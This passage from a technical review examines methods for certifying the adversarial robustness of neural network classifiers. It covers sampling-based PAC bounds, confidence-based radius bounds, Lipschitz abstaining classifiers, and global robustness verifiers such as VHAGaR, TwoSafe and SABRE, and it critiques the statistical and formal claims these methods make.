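The error calculation has a more serious problem. Hoeffding's inequality requires a range that contains every possible score, which is 0 to 1 here because the scores are probabilities. Levy and colleagues instead used five standard deviations on either side of the mean, because almost all values of a normal distribution lie within that range. With the correct range, the bound on the chance of an error above 5 points is 2 exp(−2 × 100 × 0.05²) = 1.21. A probability can never exceed 1, so this bound provides no guarantee. A 5-point margin at 95% confidence would require 738 images per class.

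The scores cannot be close to normally distributed. A 0.16% chance of error for ships implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. A normal distribution with that spread and a mean of 99.52% would put about 43% of the scores above 100%, which is impossible. The scores must be bunched near 100% with a tail of lower ones, and a sample of 100 could miss a few very low scores.

The 99.91% result for aeroplanes also has a narrow scope, because Levy and colleagues, who were interested in aviation, tested this class only on pictures of one airliner, the Airbus A320-200. They expected a high score because the training data includes that type. They did not restrict the other nine classes in this way. They make their guarantee conditional on representative samples, which they say usually require an expert to select.

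### PAC verification with a character generator

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) starts from the first kind of failure probability, the chance that a random input has an adversarial example within a given distance. Its method is a form of PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, which here means that the estimate is within a chosen error of the true value with a chosen confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 random inputs are enough for an error of at most one percentage point at 95% confidence.

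The inputs are random samples from a program that composes handwritten characters out of random strokes, so the guarantee applies to the characters this program produces.

Because most networks have some adversarial examples near most inputs, the definition can be relaxed so that an input fails only if more than a share t of its random perturbations change the label. Plotting the share of inputs that pass against t gives the cumulative robustness curve. As t falls towards zero, the curve falls towards the share of inputs with practically no adversarial examples.

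Random sampling has difficulty measuring the share of perturbations that cause errors when that share is very small. If one perturbation in ten billion causes an error, 100,000 random perturbations will almost never include one that does. One remedy is multi-level splitting, which starts with 200 random perturbations and keeps the 20 that bring the network closest to an error. It generates new perturbations from those, again keeps the closest tenth, and repeats this until it finds errors. Each round narrows the search by a factor of ten, so if ten rounds are needed, the share is about one in ten billion.

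Splitting is too slow to apply to every input, so the ACE algorithm uses it on only some of them. For every input, it also makes a quick estimate from 200 random perturbations. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the margin between the best wrong label and the reference label, and assumes that the margin is normally distributed. ACE then fits a regression on the inputs that have both estimates and uses it to correct the quick estimates for the rest.

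The table gives the share of inputs that pass at three values of t, with the standard deviation over 30 runs in brackets.

| Method | Inputs | Time | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 7,357 s | 96.7% (4.5) | no failures found | no failures found |
| Splitting on every input | 70 | 7,262 s | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
| ACE, splitting on 60 inputs | 800 | 6,878 s | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

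A network that passes the test on 95% of inputs at one threshold passes on only about 74% at a much stricter one. The share of inputs with no adversarial examples could be lower still, and testing at a threshold t above zero cannot determine it.

The PAC guarantee applies to plain sampling with enough inputs, but not to ACE. ACE uses a regression and an approximate normal distribution to predict the results for 740 of the 800 inputs, and Hoeffding's inequality does not cover errors in those predictions. The standard deviations show that repeated runs agree, but the runs would also agree if the regression made the same error every time.

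### Certifying radii from the network's confidence

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compute a lower bound on a new input's safe radius. The bound depends only on how confident the network is in its answer, and it may be wrong for a small share of inputs.

The evaluator draws a large random sample and finds each input's safe radius and the network's confidence in its label. For a new input with confidence κ, the lower bound on the safe radius is the smallest radius among the sampled inputs with confidence of at least κ. For instance, if the smallest radius among sampled inputs with at least 99% confidence is 0.02, a new input with 99% confidence gets a bound of 0.02.

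For one pair of confidence and radius fixed in advance, this is the zero-failure calculation again. At 99% confidence, about 46,000 inputs without a counterexample show that fewer than one input in 10,000 is a counterexample, meaning that it has at least the given confidence and a smaller radius than the bound. But the evaluator reads the bounds off the sample, so the guarantee has to hold for every possible pair at once. Blohm and colleagues use a result from learning theory about samples that hit every sufficiently likely region. Leaving out a negligible term, the required sample size s satisfies

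s ≥ (2/(q ln 2)) × (ln(2/α) + 2 ln(2s)),

where q is the tolerated share of counterexamples and α the probability that the guarantee is wrong. With q = 0.0001 and α = 0.01, s is 989,534, about 21 times as many inputs as for a single pair.

The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, because only two numbers per input matter. The amount of computation needed to find each radius still depends on both.

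The share q refers to all inputs, while a user wants to know about inputs that reach a certain confidence level. If such inputs make up at least 1% of the distribution, the share of them that violates the bound is below 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. The method gives no bound for confidence levels that fewer than 1% of inputs reach.

Blohm and colleagues ran the procedure 230 times on 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters, and checked the bounds on 10,000 separate test images. In 211 runs, violations stayed within the guaranteed limit. In the worst of the other 19, 1.7% of sufficiently confident test images violated a bound that should have failed for at most 1%. Those 19 runs are 8% of the total, and the intended error rate was 1%, but a random test set can show slightly too many violations even when the guarantee is true.

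A likely reason is that the samples were not fresh draws from the input distribution. The experiments needed up to 989,534 images, so Blohm and colleagues generated them by adding random noise to the 10,000 or 12,000 images they had set aside from the training data. Under their theorem for such cases, the 1% limit becomes (0.0001 + Λ)/(0.01 − Λ) if no event's probability differs by more than Λ between the sampled distribution and the real one. A Λ of 0.001 raises the limit to 12%, and a Λ of 0.01 leaves no limit. The theorem therefore guarantees little at these settings, and the evidence that the bounds carry over comes mainly from the test images.

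The meaning of the bounds also depends on how the evaluator finds the radii. In 150 runs, Blohm and colleagues used an attack, so the guarantee covers only how close to an input this attack finds an adversarial example. In the other 80 runs, they used an incomplete verifier, whose lower bounds are proven, and 78 were consistent with the guarantee. Each verifier run used 31,635 images and a looser limit of 5%, and took about eight minutes for a small MNIST network and four hours for one with 1.7 million parameters.

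### A proposal for regulatory certificates

Levy and Perl propose that regulators use RoMA and gRoMA to certify AI systems before deployment. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be robust but don't set an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure it. Under their scheme, a public authority first sets a maximum failure probability and the range of perturbations the system must withstand. The developer then runs the tools, and the system passes if the upper limit on its failure rate is no higher than the maximum.

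Their example is a car's emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They take the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion hours and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, according to how often each occurs. They use the example to illustrate the procedure and leave certifying a real system to future work.

They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the required sample size in advance, but do not give the figure. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take roughly 73,000 years at a million per second. The zero-failure calculation requires far fewer samples, 4.6 billion, but none may fail. Even this calculation treats a permitted rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour as a rate per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every misread image counted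 as a failure, the permitted rate per image would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

RoMA can report such tiny probabilities from few samples only because it extrapolates. In a normal distribution, a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a value six standard deviations above the mean. A thousand random perturbations rarely produce a value more than about three and a half standard deviations above the mean, so a test of normality has no data near six. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which RoMA came within one percentage point of the exact probability on small aircraft networks. That is accurate enough for comparing networks, but an error of one percentage point is ten million times as large as a probability of 10⁻⁹.

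They acknowledge many of the limitations. The scores of language models often fail the normality test when the perturbations are typing errors. The formal guarantee then no longer holds, although in one exhaustive check the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic region and so certify an unsafe system. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs unlike those tested, and it becomes invalid when the system or its surroundings change. Tests based on Hoeffding's inequality may also reject systems that are safe enough. Levy and Perl add that industry has not yet adopted the tools, and that a badly chosen range of perturbations would certify the wrong property.

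## Why the mean cannot be a formal guarantee

A formal guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Exact safe radii provide such a guarantee only for points close to the test inputs, and the mean does not preserve the radius of each test input. Some methods can prove robustness properties over all inputs, but they rely on information about the network other than these radii.

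### Different classifiers with the same radii

Suppose an evaluator knows the exact safe radius of every test input. These radii still leave the classifier's other answers open:

1. Each radius fixes the label of every valid input in a ball around its test input.
2. The label changes somewhere at the edge of the ball, since otherwise the safe radius would be larger.
3. Choose one such place for each ball. Keep the classifier as it is inside the balls and very close to the chosen places, and change its labels anywhere else in any way.
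4. Every test input has the same safe radius as before, so the mean is also the same.

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, label numbers between 0 and 1. The right label is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. Classifier A always gives the right label. Classifier B agrees with A between 0.25 and 0.75, but elsewhere its label switches between 0 and 1 every 0.001. The test inputs are 0.4 and 0.6.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
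|---|---|---|
| Safe radius of 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe radius of 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean safe radius | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy if all inputs are equally likely | 100% | 75% |
| Population mean if all inputs are equally likely | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Neural networks can differ in the same way. A ReLU network can represent any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, so someone could add to one label's score a narrow spike that is zero in all the tested balls. A proof that no such spike exists needs information beyond the radii, such as a limit on how fast the scores can change. A random sample can give only a statistical guarantee on how often inputs in use would hit the spike.

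### What the mean implies for one test input

The mean alone does not certify any test input that the evaluator might pick. If n radii have a mean of m and none exceeds B, the other n − 1 radii add up to at most (n − 1)B. The chosen input therefore has a radius of at least

nm − (n − 1)B.

With 100 test inputs and a maximum radius of 0.4, the mean guarantees that any given input has a positive radius only if it is above 0.396. Otherwise, that input could have a radius of zero and the other 99 could account for the whole mean. A mean of m implies that at least one test input has a radius of m or more, but not which one, even though the evaluator had a proof for each input before averaging.

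### How much of the input space the balls cover

The valid MNIST images fill a cube with sides of length 1 in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. An L∞ ball of radius 0.05 is a smaller cube with sides of length 0.1, and its volume is 0.1⁷⁸⁴ = 10⁻⁷⁸⁴. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images. If each had a radius of 0.05, the balls would cover at most 10⁻⁷⁸⁰ of the cube, and less if they overlapped. If each had a radius of 0.4, the balls would still cover at most about 10⁻⁷² of the cube.

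However, the fraction of the cube's volume that the balls fill is not the probability that an input falls inside them. Nearly every point in the cube looks like random noise, which a digit classifier may never receive. If a camera only produced images within 0.05 of a tested one, the balls would contain every image it produced, despite their tiny volume.

A new handwritten digit lies in one of the certified balls around the test images only if each of its 784 pixels is within 0.05 of the corresponding pixel in a single test image. Separately written digits almost never match that closely, so the certificates would cover hardly any new digits, even though the classifier might be just as robust on them.

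### Why no useful classifier is safe around every input

The guarantee cannot be extended by requiring a safe radius of at least ε for every possible input, because no classifier that uses more than one label can satisfy this, however small ε is.

The smallest safe radius over all inputs is zero for any classifier that gives two images different labels. The image halfway between those two has a different label from at least one of them, which gives a pair with different labels at half the original distance. Repeating this halves the distance each time. If the original images are 10 apart, ten steps lead to two images less than 0.01 apart with different labels, so each has a safe radius below 0.01. Further steps bring the radius as close to zero as desired.

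When distance is the number of changed pixels, one can turn one image into another with a different label by changing one pixel at a time. The label must change at some step, so some image has a safe radius of zero. This is true of any network, including the one for which Ruan and colleagues reported a "global robustness" of 2.1 pixels. The image with zero radius may be a meaningless mixture of two digits.

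In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) trained a linear classifier that takes a single number as input. They used five points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 with label 1. The predicted label changes at about 0.6946. The mean safe radius of the five points is 0.339, but the point 0.7 has a radius of only 0.0054, and an input at the boundary has a radius of zero.

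The population mean can still be large, because inputs near a boundary may be rare. A property that covers all inputs has to allow for these inputs. Researchers have done this by letting the classifier abstain, by requiring robustness only where the classifier is confident, or by limiting how much its scores change instead of requiring the label to stay the same.

### Letting the classifier abstain

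*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* adds "abstain" as a possible answer. A classifier is globally robust at ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. Inputs near a boundary would otherwise violate this property, but the classifier can abstain on them.

The method relies on an upper bound Kᵢ on how fast the score for label i can change anywhere in the input space. If the network prefers label j, its score can fall by at most Kⱼε within distance ε, while the score of another label i can rise by at most Kᵢε. The classifier therefore computes

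y⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε],

where yᵢ is the score of label i, and answers only if yⱼ is larger than y⊥. Suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 2, and every K is 2. At ε = 0.5, y⊥ is 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4, so the classifier answers. At ε = 1 it is 6, so the classifier abstains.

Each answer comes with a proof that the original network is safe within ε of the input. So two inputs with different answers must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would need both labels.

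The bound K comes from the network's weights. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most some factor, and the product of these factors limits how much the whole network can stretch it. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the product was more than ten million. This is too large to be useful, because guaranteeing a prediction at an L2 distance of 0.14 would require the top score to lead by over a million. Training the network to avoid abstaining reduced the bound to 15.8.

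The table gives the results for networks trained in this way. Robust accuracy lies between the figures in the last two columns.

| Dataset | ε (L2) | Accuracy without perturbation | Accuracy under attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

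The property holds for every input, but a classifier that always abstains also has it. We therefore need the certified accuracies to judge whether the guarantee is useful, and they again describe only a test set.

This approach now works for very large networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate. At ε = 1, they report gains in certified robust accuracy of up to 8% over earlier models of this kind. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, notes that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite limit on its rate of change. The difficulty is knowing that limit and making it small enough for useful certificates.

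The guarantee also depends on K being a true upper bound. Programs often compute the stretch factors by power iteration, which approaches the correct value from below, so stopping early gives a bound that is too small. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) show in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that earlier certifiers can wrongly certify inputs, and that an attacker could exploit this. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs about programs.

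### Requiring robustness only for confident answers

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* leaves the network unchanged and determines how confident it must be for its answer to be safe. Confidence is the score of the chosen label minus the highest other score. For a given label and type of perturbation, the tool VHAGaR looks for the smallest δ such that no permitted perturbation changes the label of any input classified with a confidence of at least δ.

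VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network as an optimisation problem, one for an unknown input and one for its perturbed version. A solver searches for the input with the highest confidence whose perturbed version gets a different label. A safe δ must be higher than the confidence of any such input. The solver also computes an upper limit on the confidence of such inputs, and any δ above this limit is safe. If the solver runs out of time, the results so far still give an interval that contains the smallest safe δ.

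To save time, VHAGaR computes in advance which neurons must behave alike in the two copies, and runs an attack that varies both the inputs and their perturbations. With a three-hour limit, the interval was 1.9 percentage points wide on average, where 100% is the highest confidence any input can reach. The average width was 154.7 points for Marabou, a general verifier adapted to the same task.

The table shows results for L∞ perturbations of MNIST networks, averaged over pairs of labels and given as percentages of the maximum confidence. The last column comes from a simpler method, which involved perturbing 70,000 dataset images and recording the highest confidence at which a label changed.

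| Network | ε | Confidence needed for safety | Highest confidence on a dataset image | Highest failure found from dataset images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 26% |
| | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 42% |
| 550 neurons | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 12% |
| | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% | 18% |
| 2,077 neurons | 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 12% |

These results show that a finite test can miss failures. For the largest network, VHAGaR found failures at confidences up to about 25%, whereas someone relying on the dataset images might think that any answer with a confidence above 12% was safe. The inputs that cause these failures need not look like digits, because VHAGaR searches the whole cube.

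A valid guarantee can also be too weak to help with real images. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the 550-neuron network requires a confidence of at least 49% on average, but no dataset image gets above 30%, so for a typical pair of labels the guarantee covers none of these images.

Other work defines confidence as a probability between 0 and 1, which the network computes from all its scores. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) presents the first automated method for verification under this definition. The method could handle networks with two to five labels, and its tests covered networks of up to 15 ReLU neurons.

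*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 500 ReLU neurons with a tool called TwoSafe. TwoSafe follows two nearby inputs through the network together and keeps a separate bound on the difference between them. This bound is much tighter than one found by analysing each input alone and subtracting the results. If the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the set of input pairs into smaller sets and repeats the analysis.

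The original property forbids any label change within ε of an input whose confidence is above a threshold τ. The relaxed, symmetric version forbids a label change only if both inputs have confidence above τ. If a network labels one image "dog" with 95% confidence and another image within ε of it "cat" with 60% confidence, it violates the original property at τ = 0.8 but not the symmetric one. With the symmetric version, a user who rejects every answer with confidence at or below τ gets the same kind of guarantee as from a classifier that abstains.

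The largest network in the TwoSafe experiments recognises human activities, such as walking, from 561 sensor readings. For perturbations of up to 1/200 of each sensor's range, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property at τ = 0.9 in 11 seconds, while the original property was still undecided after two hours. At τ = 0.6, TwoSafe found a counterexample even to the symmetric property.

If no input reaches the threshold, the property holds but guarantees nothing. Athavale and colleagues found inputs above the threshold for all their networks except the one for avoiding aircraft collisions, so the proofs for that network may guarantee nothing.

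### Limiting how much the outputs change

The definition that Katz and colleagues used requires that if two inputs in a region are within ε of each other, a given output differs by at most δ between them. It does not mention labels, so it suits networks whose outputs are quantities, such as a car's acceleration.

Limiting how much a classifier's scores can change does not by itself keep the label fixed, because two close scores can swap places after a very small change. But if no score changes by more than δ, the label cannot change when the classifier is confident, with its top score leading by more than 2δ.

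*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool for proving such limits. SABRE runs two copies of the network and bounds the difference between corresponding neurons. When a ReLU neuron receives two different values, the difference between its outputs lies between zero and the difference between its inputs. Knowing the sign of the difference therefore gives a tighter bound, so SABRE considers the positive and negative cases separately.

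SABRE was tested on 817 problems, with networks of 305 to 9,518 neurons. An earlier tool, RaVeN, solved 115 of the problems, and SABRE solved another 204, which left about 61% unsolved. On a CIFAR-10 network, splitting on the state of single neurons solved 31 of the remaining problems, while SABRE's splitting on differences solved 23.

Fukuda and colleagues call the property global robustness, but for image networks they checked only a small box around one image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no pixel could differ from its value in that image by more than 12/256, or about 0.047. The box is smaller than the balls of radius 0.05 described above, so these proofs leave almost all of the input space unchecked. For the aircraft network, they took the region from the operating conditions in the original benchmark.

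### The criticism of claims based on sampled points

Izza and Marques-Silva draw a much stronger conclusion from the boundary problem. They argue that, since every non-constant classifier has inputs without a positive safe radius, any classifier declared locally robust "is guaranteed not to be so". They apply this argument to the verification competition VNN-COMP, whose organisers draw test inputs at random from datasets, and to methods that certify robustness, including randomized smoothing. They consider efforts to prove local robustness misguided, but they value the same tools for explaining a classifier's decisions.

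They accept that Ruan and colleagues' guarantee holds if every input the network receives in use is in the finite test set, but object that nobody would need a machine-learning model if the inputs were known in advance.

They also used a solver to search for counterexamples in each of 13 binarized networks, whose internal signals take only two values. A counterexample was a pair of inputs that differed in one pixel but received different labels. The solver found one every time, in at most 158 seconds. Such pairs must exist, by the one-pixel-at-a-time argument. The experiment shows that a solver can find them quickly in networks of up to 6,244 neurons, but the pairs may not resemble real images.

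They are right that a mean safe radius over tested inputs can't guarantee that the classifier is robust at every input, but this doesn't make the individual certificates wrong. In their example, a verifier that declares the point 0.7 safe at ε = 0.005 is correct, because every input that close to 0.7 has the same label. The lack of a safe radius at 0.6946 doesn't contradict this.

Izza and Marques-Silva's argument against certification also depends on replacing a definition with a stronger claim. They quote Cohen and colleagues' definition, by which one can easily prove, for any input, that the prediction is constant within some set around it. That set can vary in size from input to input and shrink to nothing near a boundary. They translate this into safety at one fixed ε for every input, which is impossible.

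They also object that drawing test inputs from a distribution conflicts with using a verifier that considers every perturbed input, however unlikely. The combination makes sense if an attacker alters naturally occurring inputs, because the distribution then describes the original inputs and the verifier covers every change the attacker might make. They are right, though, that a distribution inferred from a small part of the input space may be wrong.

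### Certifying each input in use

The system can compute a certificate for each input as it arrives, so an operator doesn't have to predict which inputs will come. It can then answer if the certified radius is at least ε, and otherwise abstain or pass the input to a person.

This works best when the certificate is almost free. The theorem behind CLEVER provides such a certificate if the evaluator uses a proven limit on the rate of change instead of an estimate. If the vector of all scores changes by at most K per unit of L2 distance anywhere in the input space, the lead of one label over another changes by at most √2·K, so the safe radius of any input is at least

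(highest score − second-highest score)/(√2·K).

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a general form of this result for other distances. The formula holds for every input, and the lead and the certified radius both fall to zero as the input approaches a decision boundary.

Once K is known, certifying a new input only requires running the network. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds with the networks in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* and about ten hours with randomized smoothing. Complete verification took Bosman and colleagues hours per image, which is too slow for most live systems.

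A certificate is useful even if an attacker has already altered the input. If the system receives x and certifies it at ε, then the network gives every input within ε of x the same label, including the original if the attacker moved it by no more than ε. The attacker therefore cannot have changed the answer. But the attacker may be able to make the system abstain, and the certified answer may have been wrong even without the attack.

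*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, which has real-number parameters, from the deployed one. A certificate proved for the theoretical network covers the deployed one only if the proof also accounts for rounding.

### What each method certifies

Every entry in the table assumes that the proof software is correct and that its arithmetic matches the deployed network.

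| Method | What it certifies | For which inputs | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of exact radii or proven bounds | The average radius, or an interval that contains it | The test set as a whole | None |
| Complete verification of one input | No label change within a stated distance | The named input | None |
| Random sample of exact radii | Limits on the population mean or on the share of inputs that fail, at a stated confidence | The input distribution as a whole | Independent draws from that distribution; a cap on the radii for an upper limit on the mean |
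| Confidence-based bounds from Blohm and colleagues | A lower bound on the radius that fails for at most a small share of inputs, at a stated confidence | Inputs from the distribution that reach a given confidence level | Independent draws; proven radii |
| Randomized smoothing | No label change within the certified radius, at a stated confidence | Each input submitted | The system uses the smoothed classifier |
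| Abstaining classifier from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* | No two inputs within the stated distance receive different labels | All inputs | A true upper bound on how fast the scores change; the user accepts abstentions |
| VHAGaR, from *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* | No permitted perturbation changes a label given with enough confidence | All valid images | None, but the required confidence may exceed that of any real image |
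| TwoSafe with the symmetric property, from Athavale and colleagues | No two inputs within ε receive different labels if both are above the confidence threshold | All inputs in a stated box | The user rejects answers at or below the threshold |
| SABRE, from Fukuda and colleagues | An output changes by at most δ between inputs within ε of each other | All pairs in a stated box, which is small for image networks | None |
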